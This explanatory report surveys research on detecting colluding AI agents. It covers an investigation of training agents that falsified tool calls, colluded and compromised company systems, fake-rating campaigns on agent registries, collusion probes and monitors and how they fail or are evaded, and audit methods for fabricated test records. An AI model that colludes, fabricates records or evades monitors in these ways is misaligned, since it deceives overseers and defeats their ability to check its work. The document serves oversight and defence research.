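The analysts made some simple mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The analyst that wrote up the "isolated diagnostics" submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

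Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have caught one. They also worry that reading about agents that collude might make an analyst more likely to collude with them. Even an honest analyst may share the blind spots of agents that run on the same model.

This weakness especially affects the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because that finding depends on what the analysts did not report. The 96 cases are fairly secure, because a person can look up a falsified tool call once an analyst has pointed to it.

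### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, drawing partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. According to them, OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it supplied, and its researchers said that systems designed to detect severe deception had found nothing notable so far, though they had not finished scanning.

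In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI also discussed the incident. It said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine that later period, so they cannot say whether agents used their new access to alter transcripts.

OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, such records would rank below ones that an auditor had obtained directly. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

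### Ratings that cite no transaction

ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents can register an identity and receive ratings, meant to help an agent decide whether to deal with one it doesn't know. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. By then, 173,473 agents had registered and 34,461 had at least one rating.

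The registry stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. Anyone else can leave a rating without having used the agent. Reviewers may attach a file that cites a payment or a task, but the registry does not require the file or check its contents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average ratings per reviewer | 4.9 | 387.4 | 40.0 |
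| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A reviewer might have paid an agent without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. These figures are upper limits for this kind of payment, because they count a payment to anyone, not just to the agent under review. Some of the other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in another way, so the rest of the ratings are not necessarily invented. But an overseer who put them in a transaction graph would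 see thousands of approvals with almost no payments.

### Who the reviewers are

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination by tracing the money that reviewers use for transaction fees. A new blockchain account, or wallet, usually needs some cryptocurrency before it can post a rating, and the blockchain records who sent it. The researchers flagged reviewers whose first funds led back to the same source.

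On BSC, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Most of these ratings were 70, and 6,295 of them appeared within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

The pattern on Base was even more regular. One operator funded 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets made another transaction afterward. This is hard to explain as the work of 80 independent customers.

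Common funding is weaker evidence when the behaviour is less uniform. Strangers may get their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, or a company may pay the fees of its real customers. The paper's abstract says the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but the method section more cautiously assigns them to "candidate" campaigns. The study has no list of reviewers known to be independent, so it cannot give a false positive rate.

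The last row of the table depends on the same flags. Xiong and colleagues removed every rating by a flagged reviewer and counted the agents that had none left. The percentages are shares of rated agents, not of all registered agents. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents lost all their ratings. Those agents or their owners did not necessarily arrange the ratings, since a reviewer can rate an agent without its owner's involvement.

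The flagged ratings did not always raise agents' scores. For agents with ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. Those ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base.

### How easily the average moves

Even a few false ratings can change an agent's average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to lift the average to a target t is

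n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings that average 85 would need two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. On each of the three chains, the median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed only one. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

In practice the registry sets no meaningful maximum rating, so a single extreme value can outweigh more than a thousand honest ratings. Reviewers also use the rating field differently, some for a score out of five, some for a score out of 100, and some for an agent's revenue in dollars.

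The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves other services to choose reviewers and calculate scores. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each reviewer's weight, and requiring evidence of a transaction. A median resists a few extreme values, but it would not correct the scores of the agents on BSC and Base whose ratings all came from flagged reviewers.

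### AI agents or human operators

The registry data do not show that AI agents colluded. The funding trail shows who funded a wallet, but not whether a person, a simple script or a language model chose the ratings. A script could easily have produced the identical behaviour of the 80 wallets on Base. If one person ran that script, there was only one decision-maker and so no collusion between agents.

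Many of the rated "agents" may not have been working AI systems either. Only 3% of the registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service. The data are therefore more useful as a warning about records that AI agents may consult before paying a stranger than as evidence of how AI agents behave.

We can learn more about AI behaviour from the July incident, because the transcripts contain the agents' own reasoning and the investigators report no human instruction to tamper. People still shaped the situation. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how much of the agents' behaviour that training explains.

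### AgentValve's limit on trust

An agent that has to pay strangers may be unable to find out who controls their ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits how much money false ratings can cost. Each arrow of trust has a capacity, as in the maximum-flow rule for resisting Sybil identities, but here the capacity is an amount of money. A payment goes ahead only if enough unused capacity leads from the buyer to the seller.

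Suppose honest agents have two arrows of trust into a suspect region, each with a capacity of 10. However many identities the region contains, and however highly they rate one another, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk there at any moment. In general,

F ≤ C

where F is the most that honest agents could lose at that moment, and C is the total capacity of the arrows from honest agents to dishonest ones. The limit holds wherever the boundary between the two groups lies, so the system doesn't have to identify the dishonest agents. But nobody can calculate C without knowing where that boundary is.

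The system enforces the limit by reserving capacity. If an honest agent pays 15 into the region, only 5 remains for other payments until the buyer gives feedback. The feedback then has one of three effects:

- **Positive:** the 15 becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller rises by 15.
- **Neutral:** the 15 becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- **Negative:** the system permanently removes the 15.

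Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under a rule that counted good ratings, and also under one that added up the reported value of past deals. It stayed at the original limit under AgentValve. The test confirms that the software matches the mathematics, but does not show how real fraudsters would respond.

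The limit also blocks honest payments. On a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions, the system could carry only half of 100 sampled payments even at its most permissive tested setting. The network did not have enough trust by any route for 44 of the 100 payments. On a much denser simulated network of 8,192 participants, all 100 payments went through.

A dishonest buyer could also use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits each payment route to H arrows, so the buyer can destroy at most H − 1 units of this trust for every unit it has paid to honest agents. If H is 6, a buyer that has paid them 10 units could destroy up to 50 units of trust. The buyer's actual cost may be lower than 10, because the calculation ignores refunds.

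The system also depends on the honesty of the participants who supply the first trust. It limits how much can be lost at any one moment, but not the total lost over time. A seller that delivers good work for a payment of 15 earns another 15 of trust, which it can exploit later. If the buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system treats this as neutral and restores the capacity, so a seller whose buyers cannot recognise bad work in time could cheat them repeatedly.

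## Controlled tests of detectors for colluding agents

Researchers have built detectors that examine agents' messages, the results of their choices, the internal activity of their models, or the graph of who communicates with whom. Most tests use agents that have been told to collude or that an attacker has tampered with, so that researchers know which agents a detector should flag.

Many tests report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An overseer with many honest teams also needs a threshold that few of them reach, so some studies report the true positive rate, the share of collusive runs flagged, at a threshold that flags only 1% of honest runs.

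### Language models that read the conversation

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the agents' messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tested such monitors on blackjack games. In 20 games, two of the four players secretly counted cards and signalled to each other in ordinary table talk. In another 20, all four played honestly.

| Judge | Help it received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
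|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude perfectly separated games with collusion from those without only after it had seen transcripts of the same kind of scheme, which an overseer will rarely have. The bets also gave a clue that could be checked without reading the conversation. One colluder was supposed to bet more when the count was favourable, and the correlation between that player's bets and the count averaged 0.42, versus about zero for everyone else. But it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 in individual games because many pairs carried out their scheme badly.

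*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested text monitors on committees of three to eight agents that discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. Before the vote, two language-model judges caught 10% and 25% of collusion attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. Two classifiers trained on the agents' messages caught 18% and 20%. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) also found that monitors given the full public conversation missed much of the contact between would-be colluders.

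### Regret as a measure of collusion

Because agents may discuss collusion without acting on it, or collude without mentioning it, Nakamura and colleagues also measure what agents gain and lose. They use tasks in which the auditor can calculate every agent's reward for any combination of choices.

An agent's regret is the best reward it could have obtained by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it actually obtained. The coalition advantage is

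mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the suspected colluders

Suppose four agents divide up software jobs, and the auditor suspects A and B:

| Agent | Best available reward | Actual reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The suspects' mean regret is 0.5 and the others' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. Perhaps A and B falsely told the others that the best jobs were taken. The auditor can also calculate the whole team's regret. If the best possible total was 36, the team fell short by 6 with its actual total of 30, so its regret is 6.

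A and B might simply be better at choosing jobs, so the auditor needs a comparison with runs in which they could not collude. The method also assumes that the auditor knows which agents are colluding. Trying every pair would not solve this, because some pair always has the lowest regret, even in an honest team. Regret also has no true or false positive rate until someone chooses a threshold for flagging collusion.

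Coalition advantage would reveal little in the payment example. All four agents vouch for the repair, and none gains at another's expense because the loss falls on the manager. The team's total regret would show the loss, but only if the auditor calculated the reward from the software rather than the agents' reports.

### NARCBench and its probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, which tests whether probes trained on one kind of collusion can detect others. It has three tiers:

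- The core tier has 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine and law. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusive version, two of them have secret orders to push the worse option.
- The transfer tier has six other kinds of group work, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting, with six scenarios of each.
- The stego tier consists of the blackjack games. Its name comes from steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text.

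The researchers train the probe on the core tier to separate colluders from honest agents. Training yields a direction, d, in activation space along which the two groups differ most. An agent with activations z gets the score s = z · d. A higher score means the activations lie further towards the colluders' side.

An overseer wants one verdict for the whole team, so the researchers tried five ways of combining the agents' results. Suppose the team's four agents score 4, 2, 1 and −1.

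| Method | What it uses | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | 4 |
| Deception Split | Average of the top two scores minus average of the bottom two | 3 |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier that combines the variance, range, Deception Split and mean | Inputs of 3.25, 5, 3 and 1.5 |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier that reads all four agents' activations, ordered by score | Needs the activations |
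| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents | Needs the activations |

Peak Suspicion suits a team in which one agent stands out. Deception Split suits a team with exactly two colluders. The researchers argue that no method is likely to be best for every size of coalition and strength of signal, and their results agree. The next table gives the AUROC of whichever method did best on each tier:

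| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The core results come from tests on fields that the researchers had left out of the training data, though the format was the same as in training. The figures for the other tiers somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which one worked. On GPT-OSS-20B's blackjack games, Activation Alignment scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

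At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught every collusive blackjack game but only 38% of the collusive runs in the transfer tier. If one team in 100 colluded, a detector with those transfer rates would flag 99 honest teams for every 38 colluding ones. This estimate is uncertain because 36 honest runs are too few to measure a 1% rate. Collusion was harder still to detect in larger teams, and with two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B on the transfer tier was about 0.64.

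The researchers also tested agents that had no orders to collude, in a setting much like Cahyono's, where partners could not fully check each other's work. At least one agent accepted work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than chance. Some of the 229 cases may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion, so the labels are less certain than in the main tiers.

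### AcMAS and departures from normal activity

AcMAS, a detector that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, needs no examples of bad behaviour to define what is normal. It works in three steps:

1. Run the agents on honest tasks, record the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each response, and rescale each set of activations to length 1. Their average is the normal prototype, μ.
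2. For each new response, rescale its activations, h, in the same way and calculate the divergence δ = 1 − h · μ, which grows as the agent's activity departs from normal.
3. Flag the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.12 after testing it on validation data.

The researchers tested AcMAS on agents that had received disguised malicious instructions, passed on misleading tool results, or had false information planted in their memories. Across the five test sets, it caught about 94% of the compromised agents, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Several agents could be compromised at once, and bad information could spread between them, but they had not agreed on anything. The tests therefore show that AcMAS can find agents under attack, which is a different task from finding colluders.

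### Three pitfalls in the tests

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* argues that three weaknesses in test design make collusion monitors look better than they are. Its committee experiments reused NARCBench's 50 core scenarios, with 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 runs that a monitor should not flag.

Researchers often count a run as successful collusion if every colluder votes for the coalition's option, so a monitor that sees the vote can read off the result. To show this, one study tested a rule that flags any run in which somebody voted for that option. After the vote, the rule had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion. Before the vote, it caught nothing, and the AUROC of two language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

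The paper identifies this problem in NARCBench's core tier. NARCBench's documentation is inconsistent about the source of the core activations, which is three discussion rounds before the vote according to one appendix and the final recommendation according to another. Either way, the core results cover only 36 of the 50 collusion runs, because the researchers dropped runs in which the colluders did not both vote as ordered or showed no sign of coordinating. The core AUROC of 1.00 therefore does not measure how often the probe would catch a failed attempt. In the transfer tier, the probe reads each agent's final response, which in code review includes its vote.

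**The probe may detect the orders instead of the collusion.** In NARCBench's three tiers, every colluder had orders to collude and no honest agent did. The new experiments added agents that received the same orders plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. These agents then refused in the private channel. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

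Training a probe with refusers among the honest examples seemed to fix this. The new probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. But when the researchers deleted the orders and private messages from the agents' context and had the probe rescore the same public messages, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The shortened context was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop, but another comparison does not have this problem. When colluders had the full orders, the probe flagged 90% of the runs in which they acted on the orders and 59% of the runs in which they did not.

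This pitfall affects all three NARCBench tiers, including the nearly perfect blackjack results, because the orders were still in the colluders' context when the probe took its readings. NARCBench varies the wording of the orders, and a separate check confirmed that a probe could not distinguish one random group of honest agents from another. Those precautions rule out some accidental cues, but a probe that recognised the orders in any wording would still pass. The probes did much worse in the experiment without orders, which avoids this problem.

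**The conversation may contain no evidence of collusion.** In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the coalition's option before the vote. To find out how much any reader could learn from the conversation, the researchers labelled each message with the option it supported and trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round. It caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. The new probe's 86% does not show that it interprets conversations better, because it also had indirect access to the orders.

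The same caution applies to NARCBench's comparison between probes and judges that read transcripts. The blackjack transcripts did contain enough evidence, though, because Claude separated all 40 games once it had examples of card counting.

The activations retain some trace of the agent's own decision. The researchers gave agents identical orders and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices separated colluders from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It still separated them with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers deleted the orders. The best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate, and more training examples did not help.

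In a further test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its existing threshold it flagged 21% of the honest runs along with all the collusive ones. The probe trained on free choices flagged no honest runs and only 14% of the collusive ones. Both probes had detected something about the goal, but neither probe's threshold worked well for the new agents.

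### Monitors that use interaction graphs

Graph monitors analyze which agents communicate with each other. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a graph in which each point is an agent, with its language model, role, memory and tools, and each arrow is a channel for messages from one agent to another. G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network on such graphs, labeled to identify malicious agents. BlindGuard learns to find unusual agents without those labels. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* lists SentinelAgent, which represents agents' interactions as an execution graph, among tools for auditing collusion.

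Xu, Tan and colleagues compared G-Safeguard and BlindGuard with AcMAS on their compromised agents. In half the tests, the agents worked in coordinated rounds. In the other half, each agent acted when its task was ready, as agents commonly do in practice. The table gives averages over the five test sets:

| Detector | Caught, in rounds | False positives | Caught, without rounds | False positives |
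|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 39% | 55% |
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |

When agents did not work in rounds, G-Safeguard did little better than chance and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. Both detectors model the team as a series of synchronised steps, which is inaccurate when messages arrive late or out of order. These figures come from a competing detector's developers, and G-Safeguard's results varied widely from run to run.

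Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, tested a graph monitor on agents that do work together. An auditing agent labels each message as support, a question or information, and adds an arrow of that type to the graph. It then searches for groups whose members support one another heavily. One of its suspicion scores is

α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty measures how densely the members support one another, much as FRAUDAR measures the density of fake reviews. Aggression measures how strongly they attack outsiders who disagree, and α sets the balance between the two. The monitor also looks for a victim whose share of supportive incoming messages falls sharply, for example from 60% to 20%, while most of the attacks come from a few agents.

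Only agents that look suspicious in the graph then answer multiple-choice questions, which are designed to draw different answers from malicious and honest agents. If an agent fails, the system cuts its outgoing channels.

In the main experiments, two of five agents tried to lead the others to a wrong answer. When the two endorsed each other's false claims, they misled the team on 46% to 54% of questions on average, depending on the model. Attackers that acted separately succeeded on 27% to 47%. GroupGuard detected the colluders with up to 88% accuracy. If that figure counts correct verdicts on individual agents, a detector that never flagged anyone would already score 60%.

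### Access, new settings and honest teamwork

A text monitor can work with any model if the overseer has the messages. A probe needs every agent's activations, which a company can record for models it runs itself but a customer of a closed model cannot. When agents from several organisations share a task, it may be that no organisation has access to all the models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) therefore treats detection without model access as the main open problem. Graph monitors usually don't need model access, but they do need a record of who sent what to whom.

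A probe moved to a new setting can still rank colluding runs above honest ones, but its old threshold can produce too many false positives. When *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* moved its best probe between committees and code review, the AUROC was at least 0.966 in both directions. The false positive rate, however, rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% on code review and 4.0% on committees. An overseer can correct the threshold using honest runs from the new task. AcMAS also loses accuracy in a new field until it has 50 to 100 honest examples from that field.

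A change in the agents' behaviour is harder to correct for. When the researchers told colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, one version of the probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%. Adjusting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but those agents had not been trained to evade detection.

The activation monitors also raised false alarms on legitimate teamwork. The reconstructed AcMAS flagged 76% of agents that coordinated in private for an honest reason, compared with 19% of ordinary agents. These agents also caused the worst false alarms for the probe trained on free choices, which seems to respond to private agreement more than to hidden intent. GroupGuard could also flag honest teams, because a coder, tester and reviewer may support one another heavily. Its aggression score would help only if colluders attacked someone, and the four agents in the payment example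 have nobody to attack.

Text monitors did better than probes on one set of agents that had not been told to collude. On published conversations from the setting that resembles Cahyono's, the best probe in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In the NARCBench version of the experiment, a language model found collusive reasoning in only two of the 229 cases, but it read only the agents' justifications and reflections, not their messages to each other. It would help an overseer to keep the messages as well as the justifications and reflections.

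None of these tests covers a full set of fabricated records like the one in the payment example. GroupGuard's attackers endorse one another's false claims in discussion but cannot alter past records. NARCBench comes closer with its software pipeline, where the colluders' tests avoid the flaw in their code. The best method there had an AUROC of 0.96 on Llama-3.1-70B and 0.73 on Qwen3-32B, but each figure is based on at most six collusive runs.

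The honest reviewer and deployer in that pipeline caught the flaw themselves in about two-thirds of the runs. When they missed it, the reviewer had trusted the tests and the deployer had trusted the reviewer.

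## Applying the methods to the records of AI agents

A carousel needs one party to create a false record, others to pass it on and another to claim the benefit. AI agents can fill the same roles. If the company in the payment example starts each agent for one job and deletes it afterwards, the testing agent will no longer exist by the time the manager has doubts about the repair.

| Carousel | AI agents | Payment example |
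|---|---|---|
| Missing trader | A short-lived agent that makes the first false entry and is gone at the audit | The testing agent |
| Buffer | An agent that restates the entry | The reviewing agent |
| Broker | An agent that claims the result | The summarising agent |
| Unpaid VAT | Work that nobody did | The missing test run |

A reviewing agent that writes that the test report shows a full pass has described the report correctly, even if the report is fabricated, just as a buffer files a correct tax return. The comparison with a missing trader is less exact, because a firm that vanishes owing tax looks suspicious, while companies routinely delete agents when a job ends. The overseer therefore has to save each agent's messages, memory and model version before deletion.

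Agents could also make entries that cancel out a discrepancy, as contra-trading did with refund claims. Suppose the manager's software raises an alarm when the number of tests passed differs from the number required. If a job requires 200 tests and only 180 pass, an entry withdrawing 20 tests as obsolete brings the difference to zero. The manager would notice this by looking at the original requirement of 200 and asking who withdrew the 20 tests and why.

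### Where the comparison breaks down

In carousel fraud, money has to come back to pay for the next round. AI agents may instead gain a high score or a finished task, which doesn't have to travel back along a chain, so a search for cycles may find nothing. A test run that the agents claim but never performed is a better target, because it remains missing no matter how many agents repeat the claim.

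Two copies of one model may write the same false statement without communicating, whereas two firms that file matching false invoices have to agree on the figures. An empty message log therefore does not rule out a shared falsehood between copies, and matching statements do not prove an agreement. Whether or not the sources communicated, the overseer should count the decision-makers behind the reports rather than the number of reports.

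New identities are also easier to create for AI agents. A missing trader needs a registered company and often a straw man, whereas an operator can copy, alter or restart an agent for almost nothing. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing a barely changed "Model A.1" with a clean reputation.

Unlike a tax authority investigating a trader, an overseer can restart a saved agent from the same point many times and change one thing each time to see how it would have acted. Cahyono did this with the 45 saved pairs of agents that had come to accept each other's unverified work. In some runs, Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier rounds. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The fresh copy never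 did, so the difference came from what the older agent remembered.

The result was easy to interpret because Cahyono's rule allowed only one correct verdict. In ordinary code review, honest reviewers sometimes disagree, so an overseer would need several fresh copies to see how much their verdicts vary by chance.

### Tracing records to their sources

An overseer could combine the methods from tax fraud and agent research into one procedure:

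1. Draw an arrow from each record to the records it relies on.
2. Mark the independent records.
3. Find groups of records that support one another but have no path to an independent record.
4. Compare their timing and wording with those of honest teams.
5. Rerun a random sample of the work.
6. Question the agents separately.

In the payment example, the arrows lead from the summary to the review and on to the test and coding reports. None leads to the execution log, the only independent record. For step 3, software starts at the log and follows the arrows backwards, marking every record it reaches. It reaches none of the four reports, so all four need checking. This search visits each record and arrow at most once, so it stays fast on graphs where listing every cycle would take too long.

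The arrows should show which files and messages each agent actually opened, because an agent can cite a source that it never read or that does not support its claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what agents base their work on, also distinguishes citing a source from having its support. If the test report cited yesterday's log, the arrows would connect it to an independent record, but for the wrong job. The overseer therefore has to check that the job number and code version in the record match those in each claim. Gaps in the transcripts can also leave arrows out, so it would help to trace a sample of messages first.

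He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give an exact test of whether two records are independent of each other. Let R(u) be the set of accepted original sources from which record u descends. Records u and v are independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

To be independent, two records must each have at least one accepted source and share none. If the manager accepts only records that the agents could not write, none of the four reports in the payment example has an accepted source. If the manager also accepts agents' own statements, all four descend from the coding report. No two of the reports are independent under either policy.

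The stricter policy is safer. If the testing agent had invented its report without reading the coding report, the looser policy would treat the two reports as independent sources. Even under the stricter policy, separate sources can share an owner or make the same mistake.

Evidence for this approach is thin. He and Yu tested their software on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The software let none of the 19 unsafe statements through unqualified and kept all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. But the trial involved no language model, and the software did not trace complete graphs.

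An overseer might instead ask a language model to do the tracing. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested a similar skill in twelve models. Each of its 100 scenarios contained five web pages about an invented subject, all of which depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post that admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the source's claim as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios, and the other five did so in no more than 5%. When the researchers made the wording neutral and varied only the citations, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) clearly distinguished one shared source from two separate ones.

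GPT-4o-mini, which did worst, still got 22 of 30 scenarios wrong when the researchers gave it the citation graph, but got none wrong when they told it that the claim had a single weak source. An overseer should therefore have ordinary software trace the citations and give the model the result. Colluding agents would be a harder test, because they would not admit to guessing.

### Comparing suspects with honest teams

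Many honest records cannot be linked to an independent record. For example, a reviewing agent's opinion that the code is easy to read leaves no evidence in an execution log. The timing and wording of records can help the overseer decide which groups to check first.

Suppose the company's tests normally take six minutes, but the test report appeared 20 seconds after the coding report. The testing agent could not have run all the tests. If the test report and the review also misspell the same file name in the same way, one agent probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third record. A similar general style is much weaker evidence, because copies of one model write alike. The honest teams used for comparison should therefore use the same models on similar jobs.

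Researchers have used such clues on agent records, as Xiong and colleagues did with ratings, but without reliable error rates. A search for copied text can also miss real cases, as it would have in Vaid's first experiment.

### How many records to rerun

Reruns give more direct evidence. In the payment example, the overseer would run the test suite on the repaired code and compare the result with the test report. If the suite fails, the report was wrong. If it passes, the code may be fine, but the testing agent still falsely claimed to have run the tests. Colluders might also have written tests that avoid a flaw, so the rerun should include tests that none of the agents wrote or saw.

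If a fraction f of all records is false, the chance that k random reruns find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 10% of records false, 20 reruns find one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, and 29 reruns with probability 0.95. Rarer falsehoods need far more:

| Share of records that are false | Chance with 20 reruns | Chance with 29 reruns | Reruns needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
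| 10% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 299 |

The number of reruns needed to detect a problem hardly depends on the total number of records. Twenty-nine reruns cover a tenth of the records at a company with 290 and a thousandth at one with 29,000. But if a tenth of the larger company's records were false, it would have 2,900 false records, and 29 reruns would find only about three of them. Spot checks can therefore show that a company has false records without identifying most of them.

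The calculation assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it. If a rerun exposes only 70% of false records, the chance of detection with 29 reruns falls to 0.88, and the overseer needs 42 reruns to restore it to 0.95. The sample also has to be random and secret, or agents could do honest work only where they expect a check.

Reruns, like PeerReview's replays, work better for checking ordinary software than for checking a language model's judgement, which can vary between runs. One changed verdict would therefore not show that a reviewing agent had lied.

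### How many alerts are false

An overseer who uses a detector to choose groups for investigation has to allow for how rare collusion may be. Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents, of which 10 collude. A detector catches 90% of the colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts
- 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts

Only about one alert in twelve is correct, and detectors that have been tested may do worse. For example, the probe that caught 38% of collusive runs in unfamiliar group work would give the company about four true alerts along with the same 100 false ones.

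A second check can remove most of the false alerts if its errors have different causes. An independent second check with the same error rates as the first detector would leave about eight true alerts and one false one. But if both detectors react to honest teamwork, and the second wrongly flags half of the groups that the first wrongly flagged, 50 false alerts would remain. Rerunning the work would therefore be a better second check than using another detector that looks for the same signs.

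### Questioning agents separately

Police question suspects separately so that the suspects cannot coordinate their stories. Similarly, an overseer can restart saved copies of the testing and reviewing agents that cannot communicate with each other, and ask each how many tests ran and which took longest. The overseer can then check their answers against the execution log or a rerun of the tests.

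Copies of one model may make the same guesses, so matching answers prove little. The overseer should also ask the same questions of a fresh copy that never worked on the job. If it does as well as the testing agent, the questions were too easy to guess. Wrong answers don't prove that an agent lied, because an honest agent may have lost the details when it compressed its memory. Neutral questions are safest, since a model trained to be agreeable might confess to something it did not do.

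GroupGuard's multiple-choice questions are the closest test of this step, but they were not aimed at agents that had fabricated records. Idowu and colleagues suggest diagnostic questions and controlled tests of isolated agents but ran no experiments.

Researchers have tested methods similar to several of these steps, each in a different setting. No study covered by these sources has tested the whole procedure, so its true and false positive rates are unknown.

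### External rules and logs

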